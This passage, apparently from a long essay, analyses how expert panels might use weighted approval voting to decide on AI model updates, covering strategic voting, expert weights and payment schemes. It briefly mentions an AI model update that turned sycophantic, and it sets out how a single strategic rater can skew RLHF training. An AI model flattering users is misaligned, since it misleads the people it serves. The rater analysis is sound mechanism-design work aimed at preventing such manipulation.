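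Real elections also contain a lot of short ballots. Regenwetter and colleagues studied professional societies that used approval voting and concluded, as Scheuerman and colleagues report, that many members voted as if they had a single vote. These members may not have been voting strategically, since a member who has heard of only one candidate would cast the same ballot. Such ballots also make it hard to tell whether the right candidate won. In *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* (1998), Regenwetter and Grofman compared the approval winners of seven elections with the Condorcet and Borda winners. But approval ballots don't record rankings, so such a comparison has to infer them from ballots that voters may have truncated.

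Polls on Doodle, a website for scheduling meetings, resemble an expert panel more closely in one respect, because the voters often know each other. Zou, Meir and Parkes analysed a large set of these polls and found, according to Scheuerman and colleagues, that people approve more time slots when they can see others' responses, which is the opposite of truncation. Participants may want to seem cooperative, or may add slots that already look popular so that the group can settle on one. Experts whose ballots were visible to colleagues might feel the same pressure, which would reduce truncation but could also lead them to approve updates they doubt. However, choosing a bad meeting time matters much less than choosing a bad model, and few Doodle voters have a career interest in the result.

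Saari and Van Newenhizen listed several early adopters of approval voting, including the Econometric Society and, for certain elections from 1986, the Mathematical Association of America. The Public Choice Society, whose members apply economics and mathematics to politics, started electing its president-elect this way in 2006, according to WhyDoMath's *Procedures & Applications*. In these elections a large membership chooses officers, so one ballot hardly ever decides the result and members have little to gain from voting strategically. The fact that these societies find approval voting workable is therefore weak evidence that a panel of ten would.

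The United Nations Security Council, which is also on the list for its choice of a secretary-general, resembles a panel more closely. It has only fifteen members, who know each other's positions and care a great deal about the result. But five of them can veto any candidate, and all the members vote on behalf of their governments rather than on their own expert judgement.

### Raters who train a model

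In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* what happens if raters answer strategically. In their mathematical model, a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, where each weight is how much she cares about that feature. She prefers response x to response y with probability e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y)), where s is her score. A strategic rater answers as if her weights were different.

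A single strategic rater can provably ruin the result for everyone else. In the worst case, one existing method produces a model with almost no value to the raters on average, although a very good one was available. The rater does this by claiming a strong preference about something nobody cares about. Suppose nine raters want candid answers, a tenth wants the reverse, and none of them minds how long the answers are. The developer can train the model to be candid and brief, or to be long-winded and neither candid nor evasive. If wanting candour counts as +1 and wanting the reverse counts as −1, the average is 0.8, and the candid model wins. But if the tenth rater pretends to value length at 10, the average for length is 1, and the long-winded model wins by 1 to 0.8.

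This trick wouldn't work under weighted approval voting, because an expert gives each update either her full weight or nothing. She can still vote strategically, but only through her choice of which updates to approve.

A second theorem shows how much can be lost by preventing manipulation altogether. A procedure is *strategyproof* if no participant can ever do better by reporting dishonestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof form of RLHF can do k times worse than the best possible model, so ten raters might get only a tenth of the available value, however much data they supply. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the ranked-ballot counterpart of Gibbard's theorem. The rule must then either follow one fixed rater, whom all the others may disagree with, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be worthless.

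Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof voting method can also choose at random among rules of those two kinds. A developer could pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to her weight, and release her favourite update. With the original three experts, the weighted average value would be about 0.61, slightly worse than the 0.64 they get when expert 1 manipulates the vote. Drawing two of the three updates at random and holding a weighted vote between them gives about 0.78, still below the 0.85 from honest approval. If only one of ten updates were good, this second method would include it in the final vote just one time in five. For a panel like this, it may be better to tolerate some strategic approval than to use a strategyproof method.

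Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case without lotteries or payments by taking the median of the raters' preferences for each feature instead of the average. In the example, nine raters value length at 0 and one claims to value it at 10, so the median is 0 and the lie has no effect. With enough data on each rater's preferences, the incentive to lie becomes small. The resulting model also approaches the best possible one as the number of raters grows, although a panel of ten may be too small to benefit much.

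The method assumes that the developer can set each feature independently and that the features add up to a rater's score. It could help a panel set the strength of a training signal, but not choose among three finished updates. The additive assumption is also doubtful for model updates, because changes can interact, as they may have in the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Later research treats strategic raters as a general problem for training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as acting strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers. It notes that when raters differ in ways the system can't observe, standard preference training behaves like a Borda count and can reward misreporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that how a developer collects feedback determines which preferences it observes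 and what raters give up by answering truthfully.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for training procedures that are both strategyproof and unanimous. A unanimous procedure picks everyone's favorite when they all have the same preferences. Meeting both conditions doesn't make a procedure fair, since one that always picked the same person's favorite would meet them.

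## The panel as a jury: shared aims and weights by expertise

In the examples so far, strategic approval does damage because the experts want different updates. A panel might instead resemble a jury, whose members all want the right verdict and disagree only because they know or notice different things. If every expert just wants the panel to release a good update, no expert can gain at another's expense. An expert would then depart from her honest vote only if she expected this to help the panel choose better.

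The oldest argument for trusting such a group is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options that are equally likely to be right, and each member is right more than half of the time, independently of the others. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises quickly, approaching 100%. With thirteen such members who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983, *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*).

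The theorem assumes honest voting. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that honest voting by everyone may not be an equilibrium, even when all the voters want the same thing.

### An expert whose vote decides

Suppose five experts with equal weights vote on whether to release a single update, which has an even chance of being good. Releasing a bad update would do as much harm as withholding a good one, so the approval bar is 50%. Each expert runs her own test, which a good update passes 90% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. If the update passes, she gives it a 69% chance of being good and honestly approves it. If it fails, she gives it a 14% chance and votes against it.

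Her vote changes the result only if the other four split two against two. If they vote honestly, such a split means the update failed two of their four tests, which happens to 35% of bad updates but 5% of good ones. Even if the update passed her own test, three passes and two failures would leave it with only a 24% chance of being good, so she does better to vote against it whatever her own test shows.

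Her strategic vote helps everyone, raising the panel's accuracy from 83.7% when all five vote honestly to 88.4% when she always votes against and the other four vote honestly. She ignores her own evidence, but her fixed vote compensates for a rule that releases updates too readily. If all five reason as she does, however, they always vote against, and the panel is right only half of the time.

The earlier result about votes on a single update doesn't rule this out, because here an expert's preference depends partly on what her colleagues have seen, and she can infer something about that if her vote would change the outcome.

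The developer can remove the problem by changing the required majority. If release takes four approvals out of five, honest voting makes the panel right 91.6% of the time, and no expert can improve on it by voting differently. In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) proved more generally that honest voting is an equilibrium under any optimal rule, meaning one for which no other rule would lead to better decisions when everyone votes honestly. If some expert could improve the decision by voting differently, the developer could build that change into how it counts her vote. That would give a better rule, so the original could not have been optimal.

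Experts with the same aim could also compare their evidence before voting, which would remove much of the guesswork. But Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out that private information may be an intuition, based on experience, that is hard to communicate. The testers who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o "felt" slightly off seem to have had this kind of intuition.

### The best equilibrium and the bad ones

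McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, gave the main reason for optimism about strategic voters with a shared aim. A joint plan specifies how each expert votes given what she has seen. Because the experts all want the same result, any departure from the best plan that helped one of them would help everyone, so the plan would not have been the best. The best plan is therefore an equilibrium, and it is at least as good as honest voting. For the five experts under simple majority rule, the best plan is for one to vote against every time and the other four to vote honestly.

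Ahn and Oliveros (2016) used this argument in *Approval Voting and Scoring Rules with Common Values* to compare approval voting with plurality voting. Under approval voting, voters can reproduce any set of plurality votes by each approving one candidate. The best joint plan under approval voting is therefore at least as good as any plurality equilibrium, and by McLennan's argument it is also an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to a panel with fixed weights, because a weighted expert can also approve only one update.

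Approval voting can also make it easier for experts to find a good way to vote together. Suppose three experts with equal weights all know that update C is bad, but only one can tell which of A and B is better. Under approval voting, the other two approve both A and B, and the informed expert's approval decides between them. Under plurality voting, the two uninformed experts can get the same result only if one votes for A and the other for B, which they would have to arrange beforehand.

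Ahn and Oliveros extended the comparison, for large electorates, to rules such as the Borda count. With three candidates, the Borda count gives a voter's middle choice half a point. A voter can imitate this under approval voting by tossing a coin to decide whether to approve her middle choice, which gives it half an approval on average. Ahn and Oliveros proved that if voters can almost always elect the best candidate under such a rule, approval voting also has equilibria in which they almost always elect the best candidate. The comparison does not cover instant-runoff voting.

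All these results concern the best equilibrium, and a panel may end up in a worse one. If all five experts in the example always vote against, none of them can change the result alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Ahn and Oliveros leave inferior equilibria aside, but they cite an earlier model by Goertz and Maniquet in which approval voting has such equilibria even in very large electorates. The results also assume that experts care about the panel's decision and not about whether their own votes are correct. This assumption may not hold if the developer pays them for correct votes.

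### Groups that plan their votes together

A group of experts may be able to escape an equilibrium that no expert can escape alone. The five who always vote against could agree that four of them will vote honestly, which would raise the panel's accuracy from 50% to 88.4%. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when any group of voters can make such agreements. In its model, some voters always want to accept a proposal, some always want to reject it, and the rest want whichever decision suits the facts. The right decision is the one that enough voters would support if everyone knew the facts.

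They proved that in a very large electorate, any equilibrium that no coalition could gain by abandoning almost certainly leads to the right decision, as long as neither fixed camp can settle the vote alone. Such equilibria always exist, at least approximately. Honest voting is less reliable because it works only when the required majority suits the evidence. If bad updates passed 60% of individual tests, a large panel voting honestly under simple majority rule would release nearly all of them.

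A coalition is more dangerous when its members want the wrong decision. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) considers a minority that always wants the opposite of the majority. On an update panel, these might be people who would profit from a competitor's failure. The paper calculates how large a coalition can be while some stable way of voting still leads to the majority's informed choice. That limit is higher when voters have more accurate information. It stays above zero even when the majority is only just over half, so a good result is still possible if the minority cannot organise.

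Both papers study elections with two options, equal votes and electorates that grow without limit. Their results support the idea that strategic voters with mostly shared aims can choose well, but they are weak evidence that ten experts would choose well among several updates when one or two of them may hold much of the voting weight.

### How much weight an expert should get

When experts differ in skill, as they usually do, equal votes waste information and can give experts a reason to vote strategically. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a committee of two, one who is always right and one who is very slightly less reliable. One of the two possible answers is a little more likely beforehand, and it wins ties. The less reliable member should ignore his own opinion and always vote for the less likely answer. If the perfect expert also votes for that answer, it wins. If she votes for the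 more likely answer, there is a tie and her answer wins. Giving her vote more weight than his would let her decide the outcome however he voted.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out the best weights for a choice between two options. An expert who is right with probability p should have the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

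The reason is Bayes' rule. If an expert is right 90% of the time, her approval multiplies the odds that the update is good by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and her disapproval divides them by 9. Multiplying these factors for all the experts is the same as adding their logarithms, so the panel should release the update if the approvers' weights add up to more than those of the other experts.

An expert who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. An expert who guesses gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because her approval is evidence against the update. Each weight depends only on that expert's accuracy, so the developer needn't recalculate it when other people join or leave the panel.

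The formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent, that each expert is equally accurate about good and bad updates, and that the update has an even chance of being good. If the update is likely to be good before anyone votes, or if one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the weights stay the same but the required majority changes.

The same weights can apply to a choice among several updates. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, considered voters who approve every option they think may be the one right answer. Suppose a voter approves the right answer with probability p and leaves out each wrong answer with the same probability, and all these judgements are independent. Weighted approval voting with log-odds weights then picks the option most likely to be right. This is probably the best theoretical case for using the rule on an expert panel,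 but it assumes that only one update is right and that nobody votes strategically. Judgements of different updates are also unlikely to be independent when the updates share a training change.

### One expert who outweighs the rest

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five experts who vote on a yes-or-no question. The best expert is right 90% of the time, the second best 70%, and the other three 60% each. The best expert's vote has a weight of 2.20, while the other four weights add up to 2.06. The best expert therefore decides every vote, and the panel is right 90% of the time. With equal weights, it would be right 81.6% of the time.

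This advantage depends on the developer judging Nadia's accuracy correctly. If she is right only 60% of the time, so is the weighted panel, while a panel with equal weights would be right 71.7% of the time. The two methods do equally well if she is right about 77.5% of the time. A short record may not show whether her accuracy is above or below that level. Someone who is right 75% of the time has about a one in four chance of judging at least nine out of ten updates correctly, and at the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, ten updates would take two years.

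The weights also make Nadia a target, because someone who wants a bad update released needs to persuade, bribe or deceive only her. If she always approves, the panel releases every bad update, whatever the other four think. With equal weights, it would release 48% of them even if she always approved.

| Panel and weights | Accuracy if Nadia is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if she is really right 60% of the time | Bad updates released if she always approves |
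|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | 90.0% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 89.8% | 64.9% | 85% |
| Equal weights | 81.6% | 71.7% | 48% |
| Log-odds weights, with a second expert who is right 90% of the time | 94.0% | 84.2% | 35% |

With weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, Nadia needs one ally to win. The panel loses almost no accuracy if she is as good as the developer thinks, but it gains only slight protection if she isn't. Hiring a second expert as good as Nadia works much better, because the two decide the vote only when they agree and otherwise leave it to the other members. A developer that can't find such a person has to choose between the accuracy Nadia brings and the protection of more equal weights.

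When the panel is choosing among several updates, Nadia decides alone only if she approves just one. If she approves more, each has at least 2.20 and no other update can have more than 2.06, so her colleagues choose among the updates she approved. She therefore has the same reason to truncate as any other expert who prefers one acceptable update to another, and if she approves only her favorite, her colleagues can't outvote her.

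### Weight and power

Leon has a fifth of the total weight on Nadia's panel of five, but he can never change the result. Shapley and Grofman distinguish an expert's weight from her power to decide the vote, which also depends on everyone else's weight. In one of their examples, two experts are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. With equal weights, the panel is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best experts alone. With log-odds weights, it is right 92.7% of the time, because the three weaker experts break the tie whenever the two stronger ones disagree.

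Very different weights can give experts the same power. On that panel, the three weaker experts have the same power whether each holds 2% of the total weight or 16%, as long as the two stronger experts share the rest equally. In both cases, the weaker experts affect the result only when the stronger two disagree. A small change in one expert's accuracy can also shift a lot of power. If three experts are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule is to let the most accurate one decide alone. If the weakest improves from 55% to 65%, the best rule is a simple majority, in which all three have equal power.

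A developer that publishes its experts' weights may therefore mislead readers about who controls the decision. Listing the groups of experts that can win by voting together is more informative. A panel of ten has only 1,024 possible groups, so a computer can check them all instantly.

This distinction also makes some errors in the weights harmless. In the model of Abramowitz and colleagues, a judge sets the weights according to how often she expects each expert to agree with her. A judge who is right only 60% of the time gives Nadia a weight of 0.32, but the panel still reaches 89.8% accuracy, because the weights have the same effect as 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The judge would have to be right more than 96% of the time to give Nadia sole control. In their simulations, adding more judges rarely helped, and having none was sometimes better because a judge might be incompetent.

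Overrating an expert can do more harm. When experts are almost always right, the formula turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in weight. An expert who is right 95% of the time should get a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 99% of the time should get 4.60. To tell them apart, a developer would need results from far more updates than it is likely to release. It could limit the damage by setting a maximum weight.

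### Experts who make the same mistakes

The formula's least realistic assumption is that experts make errors independently. Experts who trained in the same field, or who rely on the same tests, will often be wrong together. Suppose Nadia, who is right 90% of the time, sits on a panel with three experts who are each right 70% of the time. Log-odds weights give the three a combined 2.54 against her 2.20, so they outvote her if they all agree. If their errors are independent, they should outvote her, because three separate opinions that agree are better evidence than hers. But if all three repeat the result of one shared test, they should together get only one expert's weight, 0.85. The formula still gives them 2.54, so the panel follows the test every time and is right 70% of the time, less often than Nadia alone.

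Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping experts whose errors are linked, finding the best way for each group to vote, and then weighting each group as if it were one person. This works well if errors in different groups are nearly independent. To form the groups, the developer would have to know what each expert relies on, and the experts themselves may not know everything they have in common.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for the value of a correlated panel when experts estimate a number. If J experts' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

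J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7, and no number of them would be worth more than 3.4. Votes are not numerical estimates, so these figures are only a rough guide to an approval panel. They do suggest that a developer may gain more from one expert with a different method than from several who work like the existing members.

Information that everyone sees can have a similar effect. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2015), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, ran a laboratory experiment in which committees guessed which of two boxes contained a prize. Each member received a private hint that was right 65% of the time. In some committees, members also saw a public hint that was right 70% of the time. A committee of fifteen could have been right 89% of the time if one member had followed the public hint and the others had followed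 their private ones. Instead, members whose two hints conflicted followed the public one about two-thirds of the time, and all the committees' decisions agreed with it.

Committees of fifteen were right 67.8% of the time with a public hint and 82.8% without one. In committees of seven, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Members saw the result after each of sixty rounds but did not clearly learn to rely more on their own hints. Once most members followed the public hint, no single member could change the decision, so the committees were close to one of the bad equilibria that the optimistic theorems do not cover.

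On an update panel, the developer's own test results could serve as the public hint. If a panel had seen the good results for the sycophantic GPT-4o update before voting, its members might have discounted their own doubts. Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest showing such information to only a few members. A developer could also collect the experts' approvals before sharing its results, but the experts would then lack evidence that might be important.

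### Giving more weight to shorter ballots

A developer that knows little about its experts might try to infer their skill from their ballots. Allouche and colleagues assume that the more a voter knows about the answer, the fewer options they approve. In their model, a voter with accuracy p who faces m options approves (m − 1) − (m − 2)p on average. Solving for p using the voter's actual number of approvals gives an estimate of their accuracy, which the log-odds formula converts into a weight.

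With six updates, an expert who approves two would get an estimated accuracy of 75% and a weight of 1.10. One who approves three would get a weight of zero. One who approves four would get a negative weight, so her approvals would count against those updates. One who approves only one would get an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, which the method has to cap. A less extreme version divides each voter's weight equally among the options she approves.

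Allouche and colleagues tested both versions on three sets of answers to questions about images, where people had selected every label they thought might be correct. Approvals on shorter ballots were more likely to be right. Dividing each vote equally was slightly more accurate than ordinary approval voting in all three sets, especially with few voters. The log-odds version was clearly better in two sets but not in the third.

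The method works poorly with strategic experts because it rewards truncation. In the first example, Ines has a weight of 5 and honestly approves A and B. If the panel divides her weight, each gets 2.5 from her, and A comes last with 2.5, behind C with 3. If she drops B, A rises to 5 and wins. Under the ordinary rule, dropping B helps A only against B, but here it also helps A against C. Allouche and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if voters are untruthful, or if many non-experts are overconfident while the real experts are unsure. The method also assumes that only one option is right, but if four of six updates are good, the expert who approves all four may understand them best.

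### Overrating the experts

A developer could instead ask the panel's members to judge each other, or check how often each agrees with the majority. Grofman and colleagues report that if errors are independent, experts who agree with the majority more often are also right more often, so the developer can estimate accuracy without knowing which updates were good. But experts who share a mistake also agree with each other, so an expert who alone notices a serious fault would lose weight for disagreeing.

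People may also be poor judges of how much better the best-informed voters are. *Liquid Democracy* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which voters could delegate their votes to better-informed members, in effect letting the group set the weights. In the laboratory experiment's groups of fifteen, three experts were right 70% of the time, and the others knew their own accuracy, which lay between 50% and 70%. In theory, only those below 53% should have delegated, because each delegated vote removes an independent opinion. In groups of five and fifteen, people delegated two to three times as often as they should have in theory, and the groups did worse than they would have under majority voting.

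In the second experiment, participants watched moving dots for one second and judged whether they were drifting left or right. The experts were the 20% of participants who had done best in recent rounds. Nobody knew exactly how accurate anyone was, which is closer to a real panel's situation. Participants estimated their own accuracy correctly but substantially overestimated the experts'. They again delegated often, and majority voting by everyone again gave the best results.

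These participants were not specialists, and a developer with good records might judge its experts better than they did. But a developer that relied on reputation could easily make the same mistake and give someone like Nadia control of the panel when she is right much less than 90% of the time.

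## A payment scheme for update panels and what it guarantees

If a developer pays its experts according to how the released update performs, they have a reason to care whether the panel chooses well, but also a reason to prefer whichever winner pays them most, even if they think another update is better. The scheme that Amanatidis and colleagues designed for blockchain software has both effects, and its mathematics is not specific to blockchains.

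### What an expert earns

The model assumes that an expert's estimate of the chance that an update is good does not depend on what her colleagues think or do. In the jury models, by contrast, an expert whose vote is decisive can infer something about what the others have seen.

The experts approve or oppose each update, and opposing an update simply means not approving it. The developer releases the winner and finds out whether it is good. Nobody learns how the losing updates would have turned out, so an expert's fee depends only on the winner and on how she voted on it:

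| | The winner is good | The winner is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **She approved it** | a | −s |
| **She opposed it** | 0 | a′ |

The developer multiplies these amounts by the expert's weight, which depends on her record in the repeated version of the scheme. An expert with a weight of 5 therefore gains or loses five times as much as one with a weight of 1. The fees below are per unit of weight unless noted otherwise.

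Suppose an expert cannot change the winner and gives it a probability p of being good. If she approves it, she expects p·a − (1 − p)·s. If she opposes it, she expects (1 − p)·a′. Approving pays at least as well when

p·(a + s + a′) ≥ a′ + s,

so the fees set the approval bar at

T = (a′ + s) / (a′ + s + a).

With a = a′ = 1 and s = 2, the bar is 75%. An expert then expects 3p − 2 from approving the winner and 1 − p from opposing it. Some theorems need a to be slightly larger than a′, but raising a to 1.01 and s to 2.03 would keep the bar at 75% and hardly change the other figures.

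| Her estimate that the winner is good | Expected fee if she approves it | Expected fee if she opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An expert who votes honestly therefore expects to be paid at least 0.25, whichever update wins. She expects the least when she puts the winner exactly at the bar, and the most when she is certain about it either way. If an update she is sure is bad wins despite her opposition, she expects as much as if one she is sure is good had won, and this causes most of the scheme's problems.

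If no single expert could change the winner when everyone votes honestly, honest voting is an equilibrium, because each expert's vote then affects only her own fee. Amanatidis and colleagues expect this condition to hold usually. That may be true for a blockchain with many voters, but a panel of ten with unequal weights will more often include an expert who could change the winner.

The fee resembles a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to her forecast and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster earns most, on average, by reporting what she believes. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that an ordinary proper rule does not ensure truthful reports when the forecasts determine a decision, because only the chosen option produces an outcome to score. According to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), the decision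 rules that avoid this problem are those that give every option some chance of being chosen. Weighted approval voting gives the losing updates no chance. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments would make a single adviser honest about both the best option and its prospects.

### Paying Ines, Marek and Ruth

The panel in the first example shows what the fee does to a pivotal expert. Its bar was 70%, but raising it to 75% leaves every honest vote unchanged, because Ines puts update B at exactly 75%. As before, B wins if everyone votes honestly, and A wins if Ines drops B. The table gives each expert's total expected fee, including the multiplication by weight:

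| Expert | Weight | Everyone votes honestly, B wins | Ines drops B, A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| Marek | 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Ruth | 3 | 2.10 | 1.20 |

Ines nearly triples her fee by truncating her ballot. When the experts were unpaid, Marek could make her restore B by also approving C. With the fee, he would expect to lose 0.2 per unit of weight if he approved C and it won, because he gives it only a 60% chance of being good. He expects to earn 0.5 by opposing A. This is more than he earned under honest voting, because the chance he gives A of being good is further below the bar than the chance he gives B is above it.

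Ruth earns less after Ines's move, but she cannot do better by changing her own ballot. She could make B win by approving it, but she gives B only a 30% chance and would expect to lose 1.1 per unit. The new ballots are therefore an equilibrium in which A wins. The fee stops Marek from approving an update he considers bad, but his willingness to do so had kept B the winner on the unpaid panel.

The same holds for any expert whose only interest is the fee. If she approves an update below the bar and it wins, she expects less than 0.25, whereas her honest ballot would have given her at least 0.25 whatever won. She can therefore never gain by approving an update she considers bad, but she may gain by withholding approval from one she considers good.

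### Experts who are honest when it costs nothing

A panel of experts who care only about their payoff can settle on a very poor choice. Amanatidis and colleagues argue that such a panel always has an equilibrium. In the one they construct, the expert with the most weight approves only the update that pays her best, and everyone else approves nothing. Other experts who also think that update is good would gain by approving it, but this would only add to its lead.

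Suppose one expert has a weight of 1.1 and is sure that update A is good and B is bad. Ten colleagues have a weight of 1 each and are sure of the opposite. If the colleagues approve nothing, A wins with 1.1. No colleague alone can make B win, and each already expects the highest possible fee for opposing A. Nobody can gain by changing her ballot, although the honest support is 10 for B and only 1.1 for A. With a hundred colleagues, the honest support would be 100 to 1.1, so the loss grows in proportion to the size of the panel.

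Amanatidis and colleagues consider this equilibrium unnatural, because it requires many experts to withhold approval from their favourite update for no benefit. They therefore assume that the experts are *semi-strategic*, meaning an expert votes dishonestly on an update only if doing so strictly raises her payoff. The ten colleagues gain nothing by withholding approval from B, so they all approve it, and B wins.

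This assumption seems reasonable for professionals who would rather be honest but respond to money. But it can also leave a panel without any equilibrium. In an example from the paper, here with names and with weights that add up to 100, three experts choose between two updates:

| Expert | Weight | Chance A is good | Chance B is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 49 | 95% | 100% |
| Pavel | 41 | 100% | 95% |
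| Sara | 10 | 100% | 0% |

Lena and Pavel honestly approve both updates, and Sara approves only A. The paper uses a bar of 90%, but the example works equally well with one of 75%. The experts then change their ballots one at a time:

| Change | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote honestly | 100 | 90 | A |
| Lena drops A | 51 | 90 | B |
| Pavel drops B | 51 | 49 | A |
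| Lena restores A | 100 | 49 | A |
| Pavel restores B | 100 | 90 | A |

Lena withdraws her approval of A because she expects to earn 1 if B wins and only 0.85 if A wins. Pavel withdraws his approval of B because he expects to earn more if A wins. A now wins without Lena's approval, so she approves A again, expecting to earn 0.85 rather than the 0.05 she would expect from opposing it. Pavel's opposition to B then makes no difference, so he returns to his honest vote, and the cycle can start again.

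Fully strategic experts could stop one step earlier. Pavel would have no reason to restore B, and as long as he left it off, Lena could not make B win. His mild preference for honesty gives her another chance. The incentives are small, since neither expert can gain more than 0.15 per unit of weight at any step where the winner changes. The cycle also matters only if experts can revise their ballots or try to predict each other's revisions. In a single secret vote, it means that no combination of ballots would leave all three experts content after seeing the others' ballots.

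### How much honesty can cost an expert

Because there may be no exact equilibrium, Amanatidis and colleagues look for approximate ones, in which no expert can multiply her expected payoff by more than a stated factor by changing her ballot. They prove that honest voting always qualifies if the fees are set suitably. For experts whose only interest is the fee, the factor is

a / ((1 − T)·a′).

In the proof, an honest expert expects a fee of at least (1 − T)·a′, the amount paid for a winner exactly at the bar, and no expert can expect more than a. With a = a′ = 1 and a bar of 75%, these bounds are 0.25 and 1, so an expert can at most quadruple her expected fee by voting strategically. Ines multiplies hers by 2.8 when she drops B. This is below the limit of four, so the honest ballots on her panel count as an approximate equilibrium even though she has good reason to vote differently.

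The factor cannot fall below 1/(1 − T), because the theorem requires a to be larger than a′. Making a′ the larger of the two would not help, since a′ would then be the highest possible fee and the factor would be exactly 1/(1 − T). A stricter approval bar therefore weakens the guarantee:

| Approval bar | Penalty s when a = a′ = 1 | Lowest expected fee for an honest expert | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
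| 60% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.01 | 100 |

The factor makes the change look larger than it is in money. Raising the bar from 75% to 90% increases the maximum an expert can gain by strategic voting from 0.75 to 0.90 per unit of weight. The penalty may matter more in practice, because with a 90% bar, an expert who wrongly approves an update loses eight times what she would have earned by being right. A developer that cared most about avoiding bad updates would want a high bar but might struggle to recruit experts on those terms.

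The theorem is also not specific to approval voting. Its proof uses only the lowest and highest expected fees, so the same guarantee would hold if the developer counted the votes in any other way. It also doesn't distinguish between harmless and harmful departures from honesty. Suppose an expert puts A at exactly 75%, and B wins if she withholds her approval from A. Dropping A raises her expected fee from 0.25 to 1 if she is sure that B is good and approves it, and by the same amount if she is sure that B is bad and opposes it.

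### What an outside stake can buy

An expert may care which update wins for reasons other than the fee. She might own shares in the developer or have invented the training method behind one of the updates. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) is an early study of experts whose payoff combines a forecasting score with their own interest in the decision. Amanatidis and colleagues add an *outside stake*, g, which an expert collects only if the update wins and turns out to be good. If she thinks the update is good with probability p, the stake adds p·g to her expected payoff if it wins, whether or not she approved it.

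A large enough stake can make it worthwhile to approve an update she considers bad. Suppose honest voting would give her the minimum of 0.25, and she could make another update win by approving it. She would then expect 3p − 2 from the fee and p·g from the stake. She gains if

p > 2.25 / (3 + g),

or, in general terms, if

p > T·(a + s) / (a + s + g).

Without a stake, this limit is the approval bar. A stake of 1 lowers it to about 56%, and a stake of 3 lowers it to 37.5%. The published theorem gives the limit as the smaller of two expressions, but the second has an a where the proof derives an s. With this misprint corrected, the two expressions are equal.

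These are the lowest beliefs at which an expert could be tempted. If she already expects the full fee of 1 from the honest winner, a stake of 3 sways her only if she thinks the other update has more than a 50% chance of being good. On the first panel, Marek expects 0.4 per unit of weight from honest voting. He could make C win by approving it instead of B, but he would gain from this only if his stake in C exceeded 1 per unit of weight. His weight is 4, so the stake would have to exceed 4, the most he could earn from the panel.

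Fees grow with an expert's weight, but the value of her shares doesn't. A stake worth 3 amounts to 0.6 per unit of weight for an expert with a weight of 5, and it lowers the belief she needs to 62.5%. The same stake lowers it to 37.5% for an expert with a weight of 1. The least trusted experts are therefore the easiest to tempt, though they are also less likely to be pivotal. A vote buyer would get no discount by approaching them, because a given temptation costs the same per unit of weight for every expert.

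A developer can reduce the influence of outside stakes by raising all the fees together. If no stake is larger than δ times the highest fee, a, honest voting remains an approximate equilibrium, but the limit on an expert's gain from strategic voting rises from a factor of 4 to 4(1 + δ). That limit is 16 when stakes are up to three times the highest fee, and 4.4 when they are at most a tenth of it. Raising the fees cannot bring the limit below 4, because that part of the incentive comes from the fees themselves.

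The assumption that a stake pays nothing if the update is bad suits a system that reverses bad updates before anyone profits from them. It is less realistic for an AI company's shares, because their price might rise at launch and an expert could sell before anyone finds the fault. If an expert collects her stake whether or not the update is good, a stake of just over 2.25 per unit is enough to make her push through an update she is certain is bad, because it exceeds the 2 she expects to lose from the fee plus the 0.25 she gives up. The penalty s would have to be larger than any such quick profit to deter her reliably.

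### The claim that the winner has at least half the best support

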